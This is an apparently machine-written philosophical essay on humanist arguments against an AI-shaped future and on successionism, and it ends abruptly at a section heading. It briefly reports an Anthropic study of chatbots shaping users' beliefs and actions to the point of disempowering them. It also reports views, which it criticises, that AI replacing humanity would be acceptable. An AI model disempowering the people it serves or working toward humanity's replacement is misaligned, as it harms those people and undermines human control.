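# Humanist arguments about what a future shaped by advanced AI would lose, and whether a uniform machine mind would have purpose

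## What the humanist argument claims

Humanist critics of artificial intelligence argue that a future shaped by advanced AI could be safe and rich and still be worse than a more human one. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work, whether or not it has experiences. The critics worry about losing things such as art, wholeness, intuition and purpose. They hold that people value these for their own sake, and that a world that supplied every comfort could still lack them.

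AI is now good enough to make this a practical question. In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also produce text and music in quantities that Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, describes as "overwhelming the digital landscape". But a system that proves a hard theorem may still fail at something a child finds easy, so these systems meet the definition of advanced AI in some fields and not yet in others.

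Most public worry about AI is that it will kill everyone, put people out of work, or arm criminals and governments. The humanist complaint would still stand if the machines did what their makers intended, nobody used them for war or fraud, and every household had a generous income. Conti expects AI to destroy a way of life even if it spares life itself, and thinks that redistributing income or changing who controls the technology would do little about this. Of the public worries, unemployment seems closest to the humanist complaint. A person who loses a job loses wages, which the state can replace, but there may also no longer be somebody who depends on them to turn up, and a monthly payment does not change that.

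### Who makes the argument

A humanist here is someone who finds value in human activity and experience that does not depend on how well people perform compared with machines. The word implies neither atheism nor a dislike of technology. The philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor makes a secular case in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), objecting that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. *The Anti-Human*, an issue of the Christian magazine Comment, describes a growing habit of treating human limits as defects and dependence on others as failure. On the left, Damage's *After the Death of the Subject, Hatred of the Human* starts from the theorist James Heartfield's view that the defeat of the organised working class destroyed people's sense of themselves as free agents, and adds that something "recognizably human as such" is now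 under attack too. Boyd makes a conservative case in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, published in summer 2026. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who thinks that machines grasp parts but miss wholes, does not fit neatly into any of these camps.

Humanist language is easy to borrow because it is popular. Blaszczyk (2025) warned in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that companies and politicians can co-opt it, so the word "human" in a speech or slogan is weak evidence that the speaker holds the humanist argument.

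The argument drew several hundred people to Washington in September 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, hosted a Pro-Human Assembly. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke about lost jobs and a treaty with China, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke about executive action and computer chips. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has similarly mixed backers, from trade unions to Christian groups. The critic Becca Rothfeld, who reported from the assembly for the New Yorker on 30 September, heard other concerns. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, she met people who feared what AI would diminish even if it worked as intended, and who kept asking what education, creative work and relationships are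 for. Rothfeld herself warned that the arrangement is "a kind of Ponzi scheme that bottoms out in nothing" if people spend the hours that AI is supposed to save on still more AI.

### Final value and modes of experience

Rothfeld's image is of a chain of means that never leads to anything worth having for its own sake. Something has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Money, for example, is good for what it buys. If what it buys is only good for getting something else, the money is worth having only if it eventually leads to something people want for itself.

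Boyd, who says "intrinsic" where many philosophers say "final", illustrates the difference with two views of knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably suffer a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" against those they work or compete with. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said at a school in Manassas in 1894 that to deny people education is to "defeat the very end of their being". On Zuckerberg's view, knowledge is an advantage over rivals, and a device can provide it as well as a trained mind can. No device could provide what Douglass meant, because nobody can become educated on another person's behalf. But Douglass also called education a means of freedom, and most human goods mix the two kinds of value. As long as doing the work is the only way to get the result, nobody has to say how much of the value lies in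 each, but they do once a machine offers the result without the work.

Humanists usually find final value in modes of experience, which are distinct ways in which people meet the world, such as making art or taking in a situation as a whole. The poet Meghan O'Rourke, whom Boyd quotes, feared that writers who lean on ChatGPT would lose "the pleasure of invention, the felt life of the mind at work". The literary scholar David Bromwich makes a similar point about thinking in *Do You Want a Human World?* (2026). One person's knowledge of a fact is the same as another's, he observes, but two friends who think about friendship are not doing the same thing, and either may come to a new view without learning a new fact. The change comes from experience, by which he means thoughts and feelings bound up with one person's bodily encounters with things and people. This shows that thinking is personal,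 but not that it is valuable. To argue for its value, humanists tend to turn to thought experiments.

The best-known argument of this kind is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to write a great novel or make a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. You would choose the programme in advance, but once inside you would not know you were there. He asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected people to refuse for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than one people have made up. If Nozick was right, writing a novel contains something that a perfect imitation of the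 feeling leaves out, so a mode of experience has to include real activity and real contact as well as how it feels from inside.

The refusal is weaker evidence than it first appears. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, roughly half chose to stay. So Nozick's readers probably refuse partly because they are reluctant to give up the life they know. That can hardly be their only reason, because about half the students wanted to leave, and someone who cared only about pleasant feelings would have had no reason to swap a good life in the machine for an unknown one outside.

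Nozick's tank also differs from the future that humanists fear, because nothing in a world run by AI need be fake. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is a closer comparison. The citizens of its World State have real bodies, real jobs and real, if short, love affairs, and a drug called soma removes any remaining sadness. They have no parents and no tragedies. Because the body seems to need strong emotion now and then, doctors give everyone a monthly dose of adrenalin, called the Violent Passion Surrogate. The ruler, Mustapha Mond, says it has all the benefits of Othello's rage without the inconvenience. John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare, replies that he likes the inconvenience. The dose gives citizens a real surge of passion, but the passion isn't about anything, because they haven't loved or lost anyone.

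Huxley made his world easy to reject, however. Its state grows citizens in bottles, deliberately stunts the lower castes and trains everyone in their sleep. A reader may recoil from the tyranny but believe the comfort repelled them. To make the case about AI, a humanist has to show that the loss would remain in a world people had entered freely, one convenience at a time.

### The argument in four premises

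Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Certain human modes of experience have final value.
2. They depend on conditions such as effort, being needed, and contact with other people.
3. A future shaped by advanced AI would remove those conditions.
4. Nothing in that future would make up for the loss.

So such a future would be worse than one that kept the conditions, however safe and rich it was.

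The four premises don't require humans to be unique. Conti thinks that AI has harmed people by ending their status as the only bearers of language, but a humanist doesn't need that claim. Boles (2026) reports in *Is there a philosopher in the house?* that Jackson Kernion, who works at the AI company Anthropic, told a Harvard panel that people's minds are "not different in kind" from those of reptiles or monkeys. One could agree with Kernion and still accept all four premises. Human singing, for example, is no worse because birds also sing. The argument also doesn't depend on Bromwich's view that machines have no experience, because even if a machine had an inner life, that by itself would not give people back anything they had lost.

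A good depends most clearly on a condition when that condition is part of the good itself, as friendship requires a friend. It is harder to say when a good depends on effort. Boyd retells a conversation between Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66, and her adult son Ernie about Max, a ChatGPT companion that Celeste treats as a boyfriend. She likes not having to pick up Max's socks, and asks why love should be "so hard and painful". Ernie answers that disagreement and compromise are part of growing with love. He has a point about compromise, which requires two parties, but it does not follow that picking up socks was good for anyone. A humanist who cannot distinguish the difficulties that are part of a good from those that merely used to accompany it will end up defending drudgery.

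The claim that AI would remove the conditions is a forecast, and the evidence for it is thin so far. Boyd cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In one of every few thousand, the researchers saw a potential for "severe disempowerment", which they define as an AI shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions so far that the person's own judgement no longer really works. Milder cases turned up in about 1 in 60. These shares are small, and they measure potential rather than actual harm. They are also averages over all users, and the young may well be more exposed. Owen Yingling, a philosophy student whom Rothfeld interviewed, said that his parents love AI because they "have already become the person that they are". Nonalgorithmic relays his remark that his own generation has not yet "become anyone". If effort matters most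 while a character is forming, a survey of adult users could miss the damage altogether.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing would make up for the loss. Without that claim, it shows only that something good would be lost, which is true of nearly every large change. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and he was probably right, but few people would give up books to get that memory back. AI that cured cancers would do a great deal to offset the loss, not least because people who die of cancer lose all their modes of experience. The claim that nothing could make up for the loss seems most plausible for a later stage, when medicine and wealth are already so plentiful that a little more of either would add little to anyone's life.

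### Four routes to the loss

People could lose a mode of experience in several ways, and the remedies differ. Extinction removes the people along with everything they do. Displacement happens when machines take over an activity and leave no place for people in it. Atrophy is the loss of an ability through disuse. Substitution happens when a machine-made stand-in replaces the real thing, often with its users' full consent.

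All of them appear in *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), a story written long before computers. People live underground, each in a small hexagonal room where buttons summon food, music, baths and literature. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people and almost never meets one. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and begs her to visit.

By the time the story opens, the Machine has already taken over much of the care that people once gave each other. When Vashti says she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and cools her forehead, so nobody sits with the sick. Under the official handbook, the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". Vashti remembers visiting Kuno in the public nursery, but the visits stopped when the Machine assigned him a distant room.

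Atrophy is clearest when Vashti travels. A passenger drops his handbook on the way to the air-ship, and because the floor does not rise to return it, he feels the muscles of his arm "to see how they had failed him" and leaves the book there. Other losses are less physical. Vashti shrinks from sunlight and is outraged when an attendant reaches out to stop her falling. The same attendant points out the Himalayas but has forgotten the word for snow.

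Forster illustrates substitution with the video link between a mother, Vashti, and her son, Kuno. Kuno complains, "I see something like you in this plate, but I do not see you." The device gives a general idea of a person without shades of expression, which everyone has long accepted as "good enough". The narrator compares what is missing to the bloom on a grape, which makers of artificial fruit leave off. Vashti is content with the plate and misses nothing, which distinguishes substitution from plain deprivation.

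Humanity does not come close to extinction until near the end of the story, when the Machine breaks down. The fault becomes a catastrophe because people's abilities have atrophied, and no living person understands the whole Machine well enough to repair it. In the passage that HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops* (2015) reprints, the sudden silence alone kills many thousands of people, who had lived with the Machine's hum since birth. The underground cities die, but humanity survives through a few outcasts on the surface. A humanist would say that the worst had happened long before the breakdown, even though someone who counted only deaths and shortages would find nothing wrong with Vashti's life until the last pages.

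The story illustrates the routes but is not evidence that AI will take us down them. The present case is also harder in one respect, because AI now produces ideas, whereas Forster's Machine does not think. Vashti still lectures on the history of music, and her friends trade ideas all day. Those ideas are mostly second-hand, but they are the only occupation the Machine has left them.

### Two kinds of opponent

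Optimists about AI tend to agree that these things matter, but deny that AI would take away what makes them possible. *Being Human in 2035*, a collection of experts' essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, appeared in early 2025. In it, communications professor Andy Opel argued that separating people's identities from their jobs could leave more room for relationships, care and creativity, provided that everyone's basic needs were met. Optimists can also point to real cases such as Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student whom Boyd discusses. Simon could follow her required mathematics and science courses because ChatGPT made practice problems that her screen reader could handle. Delivery robots bring her food, so she no longer has to rely on "the kindness of friends or strangers" for every snack, and she still goes out to eat with her friends. Boyd accepts that Simon has benefited,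 but has a small hesitation about a society that responds to a shortage of kindness by reducing the need for it.

Successionists hold that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism before successionists win. Evidence that AI was eroding effort, dependence and human company could change an optimist's mind, but it would not much trouble a successionist who expects machines to do more with the future than people would. That person can accept all of these losses and still think the exchange is good.

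## Whether human ways of living are worth keeping if something better could replace them

Successionists start from a premise that many of their opponents share: a world matters because of what goes on in it. Happiness, understanding or great work might make a world good, but rocks and gas don't. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, put a version of this to a symposium in New York in September 2025. He described consciousness and the capacity for moral value as a flame, and humanity as a torch that happens to be carrying it. He asked whether we shouldn't let machines carry the flame if they could take it further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. Faggella calls a machine good enough to deserve this a "worthy successor". Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher at one of the large AI companies told her it would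 be okay if no humans survived, because the models had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. What makes a future good is the valuable experience or achievement in it.
2. It makes no difference whether flesh or silicon has the experience or does the achieving.
3. Machines could have far more of both than people can.
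4. They could do so only by taking over what people now control.

Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015 that it would be better for machines to replace us, and that anyone who resists merely because they are human is biased. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024) recounts that Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Animal advocates had coined "speciesism" for discounting an animal's pain just because it isn't human, which they compared to racism. Page extended the term to digital minds.

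The idea is older than that party. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis early this century, called people who held it "extinctionists" and traced much of their thinking to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça hold a milder version. They want artificial successors only as insurance, in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone anyway. Erler (2024) replies to them in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*

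Their version does not rely on the fourth premise, which looks like the weakest. In Alexander's hopeful story of the future, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans mostly stay on Earth. Earth is a tiny part of the galaxy, so by the successionists' own standards, leaving it to people would sacrifice almost nothing. A successionist who still wants humans gone, or out of power everywhere, needs another reason.

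### Whether favouring humans is a fault

Page's charge also depends on a standard by which favouring humans is a mistake. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams denied that such a standard exists. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs and defends his argument. Williams held that things are important only from some point of view, and that the universe has none, so nothing is important to it. People who rush to save a stranger from a fire therefore needn't believe that humans are important to the universe. It is enough that humans matter more to them, and "it's a human being" can be a reason to act without further justification.

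A critic will say that decent people should care about something less parochial, such as intelligence or the ability to feel. Williams would ask why the critic picks those properties. If the critic says they matter to us, then being human matters for the same reason. If the critic says it is simply better for the universe to contain intelligence, that relies on a cosmic ranking after all. Successionists are especially vulnerable to this reply. Faggella urged his audience to ask "the cosmic questions", and the researcher who didn't mind human extinction said he was fine with it "on the cosmic level". Samuel gives an answer close to Williams's in Vox, arguing that value is always value to someone and that people are valuable to people.

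But Williams moves too fast from "there is no cosmic standpoint" to "there is no fault". The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* object that people can criticise human partiality from a human point of view, as campaigners against factory farming do. Racists also favour those who matter more to them, and we can condemn them without a cosmic standpoint. Williams did see a difference between racism and favouring humans. Racists who defend themselves usually invent supporting reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while most people who favour humans offer no supporting reason and feel no need of one. He admitted that this doesn't prove the attitude innocent. It suggests that the attitude is deeply held, and that Page has to explain what is wrong with this particular loyalty instead of relying on the comparison with racism.

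The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that belonging to a species is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and that neither has any moral significance. If we discovered that half the people we know had silicon bodies instead of carbon ones, he says, we would hardly care, so species can't be what matters to us. Grau answers that "human" in the ordinary sense never meant a genetic code, and that we would go on counting our silicon neighbours as human. This is a good answer, but it creates a difficulty for humanists. If silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then silicon alone can't disqualify a machine. The machine would lack a shared life with us, but some machines might come to have one.

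The forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* accepts that preferring humans is a bias and argues that the bias is acceptable. A commenter asked why the capacity to suffer shouldn't be the standard instead. A reply described an imaginary AI that suffers whenever it can't take the Earth apart. The commenter said we should switch it off or reprogram it, and saw no conflict between this and caring about suffering. There may be no conflict, but that position is harder to defend for a trillion such machines than for one.

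### Two alien invasions

Both sides have used stories about aliens to test these intuitions. In Alexander's story, scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, presumably conscious, and have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander asks whether we should stop them if we could do it with some trick, such as a computer virus, and bets that even Page would say yes. He also points out how strange it would be to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

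Most readers will agree, but their agreement is little evidence of loyalty to humans, because the aliens are about to violate rights to life, liberty and property, and a visitor from a third planet could object to that as well as we could. Alexander reaches the same conclusion, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

Williams imagined a harder case, without the violence. His visitors are wiser and better than we are, and they conclude in all fairness that the world would go better without our prejudices. They would painlessly remove these and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams thought that people who judged only by impartial standards might end up as collaborators, and that the only question left for them was "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the line in connection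 with a malevolent attack, where the question is much easier to answer. Williams compared loyalty to the species to a people's loyalty to its culture when a stronger group wants to absorb it, though he knew that lies and violence have often gone with such loyalties.

The philosopher Peter Singer wrote that the right answer to this challenge is "I'm on the side that does what is right", and that the pull towards one's own species is a tribal instinct. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove us, but if one did, he thought we should accept it. Savulescu's position is less settled. He allows humans to resist out of self-interest, but he also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't answer Williams, who had asked whether resistance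 could be morally right.

Singer's answer assumes that "what is right" is the same for the visitors and for us. Williams attacked that assumption by asking what a perfectly impartial observer would be like. He argued that someone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take on all the happiness too, though Grau doubts that this would be much consolation. I'm inclined to think Singer's reply only partly succeeds. He shows that the observer need not want to destroy the world, but not that we should obey such an observer.

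Neither story covers a handover to machines that nobody forces. People might come to prefer machine company, have fewer children, and leave more and more decisions to systems that decide better. Nobody invades or violates anyone's rights. A humanist who objects to that future needs a reason to keep human ways of living that holds even without an aggressor.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a man of the left for most of his career, offered such a reason. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Applied to human life, the argument runs:

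1. Human life as it now exists has value.
2. Valuing a thing properly includes valuing that particular thing, and not only the amount of value in it.
3. Anyone who would swap it for whatever held slightly more value is treating it as a mere container.
4. So the fact that it exists gives us a reason to keep it, even if a somewhat better replacement is available.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On this view, he should have left *David* alone. Similarly, a family that loves its arthritic old dog won't put her down to make room for a livelier puppy.

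Anyone who can appreciate the statue has a reason to preserve it, while the dog's family has a special reason to keep her. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He even hesitated to endorse removing envy by genetic engineering, since some bad traits are part of the whole we cherish. This view should appeal to humanists because it doesn't require human nature to be the best possible. If evolution had produced some other valuable creature, that creature would have had the same reasons to preserve its own kind.

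Cohen's bias in favour of existing things can be outweighed. He accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, and he held that justice always comes first. Successionists promise an enormous gain, and Cohen didn't say how large a gain would be enough. If theirs is, his argument leaves only a duty to regret the loss. Pugh and colleagues also observe that people who aren't yet born are not existing things, so it is unclear how the argument protects future humans. A humanist might do better to apply it to ways of living. Singing and bringing up children already exist, outlast the people who do them at any one time, and can change without ending. All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's own examples, remained the same college after it installed electricity.

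Philosophers disagree about why existing things should have this claim. Pugh and colleagues suspect that it comes from a thing's history, since fewer people would protest if Michelangelo had only just finished *Eve* and wanted to reuse the material for something better. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) adds that people who judge actions by their results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, which would make the replacement less good than it looked. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) emphasizes psychology, arguing that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and that breaking the attachment hurts.

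The choice between these explanations matters a good deal for AI. If attachment is the reason to keep human ways of living, that reason lasts only as long as people stay attached. Vashti, who lives contentedly underground in *The Machine Stops*, would have no reason of this kind to want her son's company back. If history is the reason, she has lost something whether or not she misses it.

### The reversal test

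An opponent may suspect that Cohen has made a principle out of the common mistake of preferring something just because we already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then trade. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although chance should have given half of them the item they liked less. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60 per cent of those with very reliable service preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent wanted a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it.

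To detect status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord ask whether a person who refuses to increase some quantity would like to reduce it. If both changes seem bad, the person should explain why the present amount is best. In their example, people who fear a safe drug that would make everyone more intelligent rarely want one that would make everyone less intelligent.

One could apply the test to the share of thinking, caring and making that machines do. Anyone who thinks the share in December 2026 is exactly right needs to explain why. Many humanists would pass easily, because they would like the share to be smaller.

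Cohen escapes the reversal test for a different reason. The test is for people who wrongly believe that the present state is better, and he grants that the replacement would be better. Bostrom and Ord also allow that growing fond of a mug needn't be irrational. They note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak in value. Replacing humanity is about as large a change as there could be, and it isn't a movement along a single scale.

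Another reversal causes Cohen more trouble. If machines had taken over long ago and developed valuable ways of living, and somebody proposed replacing them with humans, the machines should refuse by Cohen's reasoning. So he gives people a reason to keep human life, but no grounds for calling a human world better than a machine one. Cohen could probably have accepted that conclusion, but it is unacceptable to a humanist who believes that nothing in the machine world could make up for the loss of the human one.

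Bostrom and Ord, writing about enhancement, discuss another view that bears on successionism. On this view, our moral duty is to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and we have no general moral reason to create extra happy beings. If that is right, people would lose a great deal by being replaced with machines, and leaving the machines unbuilt would not harm them.

### The Shakespeare test

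In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2022) looks for a standard for judging futures rather than a reason for keeping the present. He asks whether a future civilisation would still reflect something of Shakespeare's work, and whether its members could still appreciate him. Shakespeare wrote about parents and children, lovers and enemies. If a civilisation found nothing in his work, Hoel reasons, those relationships must have turned into something else, and the moral ideas that grew out of them would no longer apply. As an example, he asks what murder is to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. He concludes that we cannot make moral judgements about inhuman futures, but he also calls such futures horrors.

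These two conclusions are inconsistent, because if we can't judge a future, we can't call it a horror or a paradise. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, humour or poetry, but their bafflement would not have made our world a horror. The New Atlantis tells a similar story about a lemur-like ancestor who would be terrified to find himself among us. It concludes more cautiously that we might be just as frightened in a world of machines, and that whether that world would be superior to ours remains "an open question".

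Leaving the question open weakens the successionists' case more than their critics' case, because the successionists claim to know that the machine future would be better. This uncertainty also favours caution, since nobody can reverse an extinction. Hoel's premise therefore supports waiting, which is a more modest conclusion than his but still useful.

Hoel has a second premise, that being human has moral worth in itself, beyond happiness. He points to the plaster casts at Pompeii of people holding hands and mothers sheltering their children. This premise lets him say that an inhuman future has lost something, whatever strange goods it has gained. But successionists deny this premise, and the Shakespeare test cannot establish it.

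The test is also rough, because a civilisation can evidently appreciate Shakespeare and still disagree with his usual audiences about who behaved badly. In "Shakespeare in the Bush" (1966), the anthropologist Laura Bohannan described telling the story of *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in West Africa. They enjoyed it, so they would presumably pass the test, but they thought Hamlet's mother had done well to marry her dead husband's brother so quickly, and they blamed Ophelia's death on witchcraft.

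### Whether successors must be conscious

Most successionists would agree that the value is gone if the successors feel nothing. Faggella's flame, for example, is consciousness. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and called it a Disneyland without children. Erler describes a similar world, in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture but no conscious observer notices. He doubts it would contain much of value.

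Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good apart from how they feel, and an unconscious machine might have goods of that sort. Erler responds by asking whether you would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker if you spent them writing brilliant books that no one, including you, would ever consciously read. He expects few people to say yes. Nozick imagined the reverse, a tank that gives people the experience of writing a novel without the novel. If people would turn down both offers, they want experience and achievement together, and a successor to humanity would need both as well.

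Hoel argues that a system could be highly intelligent and feel nothing. He begins with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives notes in Chinese, and uses rule books to work out which characters to send back. People outside think they are having a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Hoel also draws on integrated information theory, a scientific theory he once worked on, which ties consciousness to how a physical system integrates information. On this theory, a computer simulating a brain could do everything the brain does and still not be conscious. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Hoel cites, fewer than 18 per cent said that Searle's room understands Chinese.

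The main opposing view is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. The philosopher William MacAskill draws on work in this tradition when he says that consciousness could exist in a computer. Hoel replies that if being conscious just means behaving as if one were, no experiment could find one without the other, and a theory that no experiment could contradict is empty. That is a fair objection to the crudest kind of functionalism, which defines mental states by outward behaviour alone. Most functionalists also consider the internal processes that lead to behaviour. David Chalmers, for example, imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. He finds it hard to believe that the person's experience would fade or suddenly vanish while they went on sincerely reporting it, so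 he concludes that the final silicon brain would be conscious too.

If Chalmers is right, a faithful machine copy of a brain would probably have experiences. We can infer much less from his argument about a system organised quite differently from a brain, which is what AI companies are building. Philosophers are also more divided than Hoel's figure suggests. In the same 2020 survey, about 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and about 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

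This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on successionism. If machines replaced us and turned out to have no experiences, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Alexander, who thinks the loss of consciousness might be a total loss, would want any successors to be provably conscious, and to be distinct individuals rather than one merged mind.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

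Kulveit (2025), an opponent of successionism, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why the view has spread among people who work on AI. People who build advanced AI have usually heard that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think well of themselves. Successionism lets them see the catastrophe as something noble. A commenter objected that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' motives before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same about people who worry about AI safety. The commenter has a point, since a comforting belief can still be true.

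Kulveit answers successionists directly in an appendix. He says they often defend the claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then behave as if they had defended the kind we are likely to get. This seems right, and Faggella's use of the word "worthy" shows he accepts that not every successor would do. Kulveit also addresses the comparison of AIs to children, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton uses to argue that we should guide AIs and then let them go. Kulveit replies that most people want their actual children to inherit the future.

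In 2026, forum users debated a parable in which someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything you say you like about forests, and calls you backward for refusing. Critics replied that plastic plants would obviously be worse, and that the fair comparison was with a better forest, one with giant climbable trees, plenty of wildlife and no mosquitoes. They were right about the parable, because a bad replacement is easy to refuse whether or not you agree with Cohen, and only the better forest tests whether anyone does. One critic said he would be delighted if such a forest existed, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value too.

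### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to turn this kind of attachment into a formula. An agent should judge an outcome, he proposes, by taking everyone's wellbeing, multiplying it by how connected they are to the agent, and adding up the results:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is someone's wellbeing and c is their connectedness, from 0 to 1. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for every being that can feel, and would therefore accept replacement by anything that produced slightly more wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks the right view is between these two, and that a parent who saves their own child before two strangers is not making a mistake.

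He measures connectedness by how much of the agent's "pattern" someone carries, which includes things like memories, values, relationships and projects. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it equally. He compares this to having only a thousand copies of *Hamlet* left, where shredding 999 loses little but shredding the last one destroys the play.

A community can use the same formula, with its shared history and culture as the pattern. Suppose a billion people have a wellbeing of 10 each, and somebody adds a hundred trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 0.01 each. Total wellbeing rises about a hundredfold. But if the AIs carry the same culture as the people, the formula divides the credit for it among everyone, so that part of the sum depends on average wellbeing, which falls from 10 to about 0.01. If the AIs carry none of the culture, they add nothing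 to the sum. In both cases, the formula gives the community no reason to add the AIs.

The result is less reassuring when the machines are happy. If the AIs have a wellbeing of 20, the value of the shared culture nearly doubles, and it would be very slightly higher still if the people were gone. The loss would then be whatever only people carried, such as private memories and ties to one another. Hendrycks counts on such ties to protect us, and wants AIs to build long relationships with particular people before they get much autonomy. But the better that works, the more of the human pattern the machines will carry themselves. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in the models was making a crude version of the same calculation.

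Among humans, splitting the credit also means that someone with unusual memories and projects counts for more than someone whose life is much like the neighbours', even if both are equally happy. Most humanists would not accept that, and they may hesitate to base the case for humanity on a formula that implies it.

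## Art made by people and art made by machines

If machines can carry parts of the human pattern, as Hendrycks supposes, art should be among the first parts they carry, because they already produce poems, pictures and stories that people enjoy. Art is also the example humanists use most often. Whether machine art involves a loss depends on what art is good for, and philosophers have given at least four answers.

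### Four things people may value in art

The simplest account is that the value of art lies in the finished work. On this view, a song is as good as it sounds, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone did.

Leo Tolstoy thought a work of art was only a means of passing on a feeling. In *What Is Art?* (1898) he compared art to an infection, in which a person who has lived through a feeling uses words, sounds or movements to make others catch it. His example was a boy who tells people how he met a wolf so that they feel his fear. The boy may invent the encounter, provided he has been afraid of a wolf. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood agreed that art expresses experience, but in *The Principles of Art* (1938) he denied that artists know beforehand what they will express. They begin with a vague disturbance and discover what they feel by putting it into words or paint.

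In his essay "Artistic Crimes" (1979), Denis Dutton treated a work of art as the end point of a performance. If you admire a pianist's speed on a recording and then learn that an engineer sped up the tape, the recording sounds the same, but you were admiring an achievement that never took place. Dutton used this idea to explain why forgery is a fault even when no one can detect it by looking.

Making art may also be good for the person who makes it, regardless of how the art turns out. Members of an amateur choir can get the full benefit even if they sing out of tune.

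Machine art affects these goods in different ways. It adds to the stock of fine objects, although writers who rely on AI seem to produce more similar stories. A machine-made love song substitutes for a person's expression. The harm to achievement is less obvious. Once a machine can write polished prose, such prose no longer proves that a person managed to write it. According to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), authors have lost publishing deals or had their books pulled from shelves after being accused of using AI, and an innocent author has no easy way to clear their name. The maker's own activity is safe as long as people keep making art, but displacement and atrophy could end it, and nobody would notice by examining the art.

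### A poem about a coat

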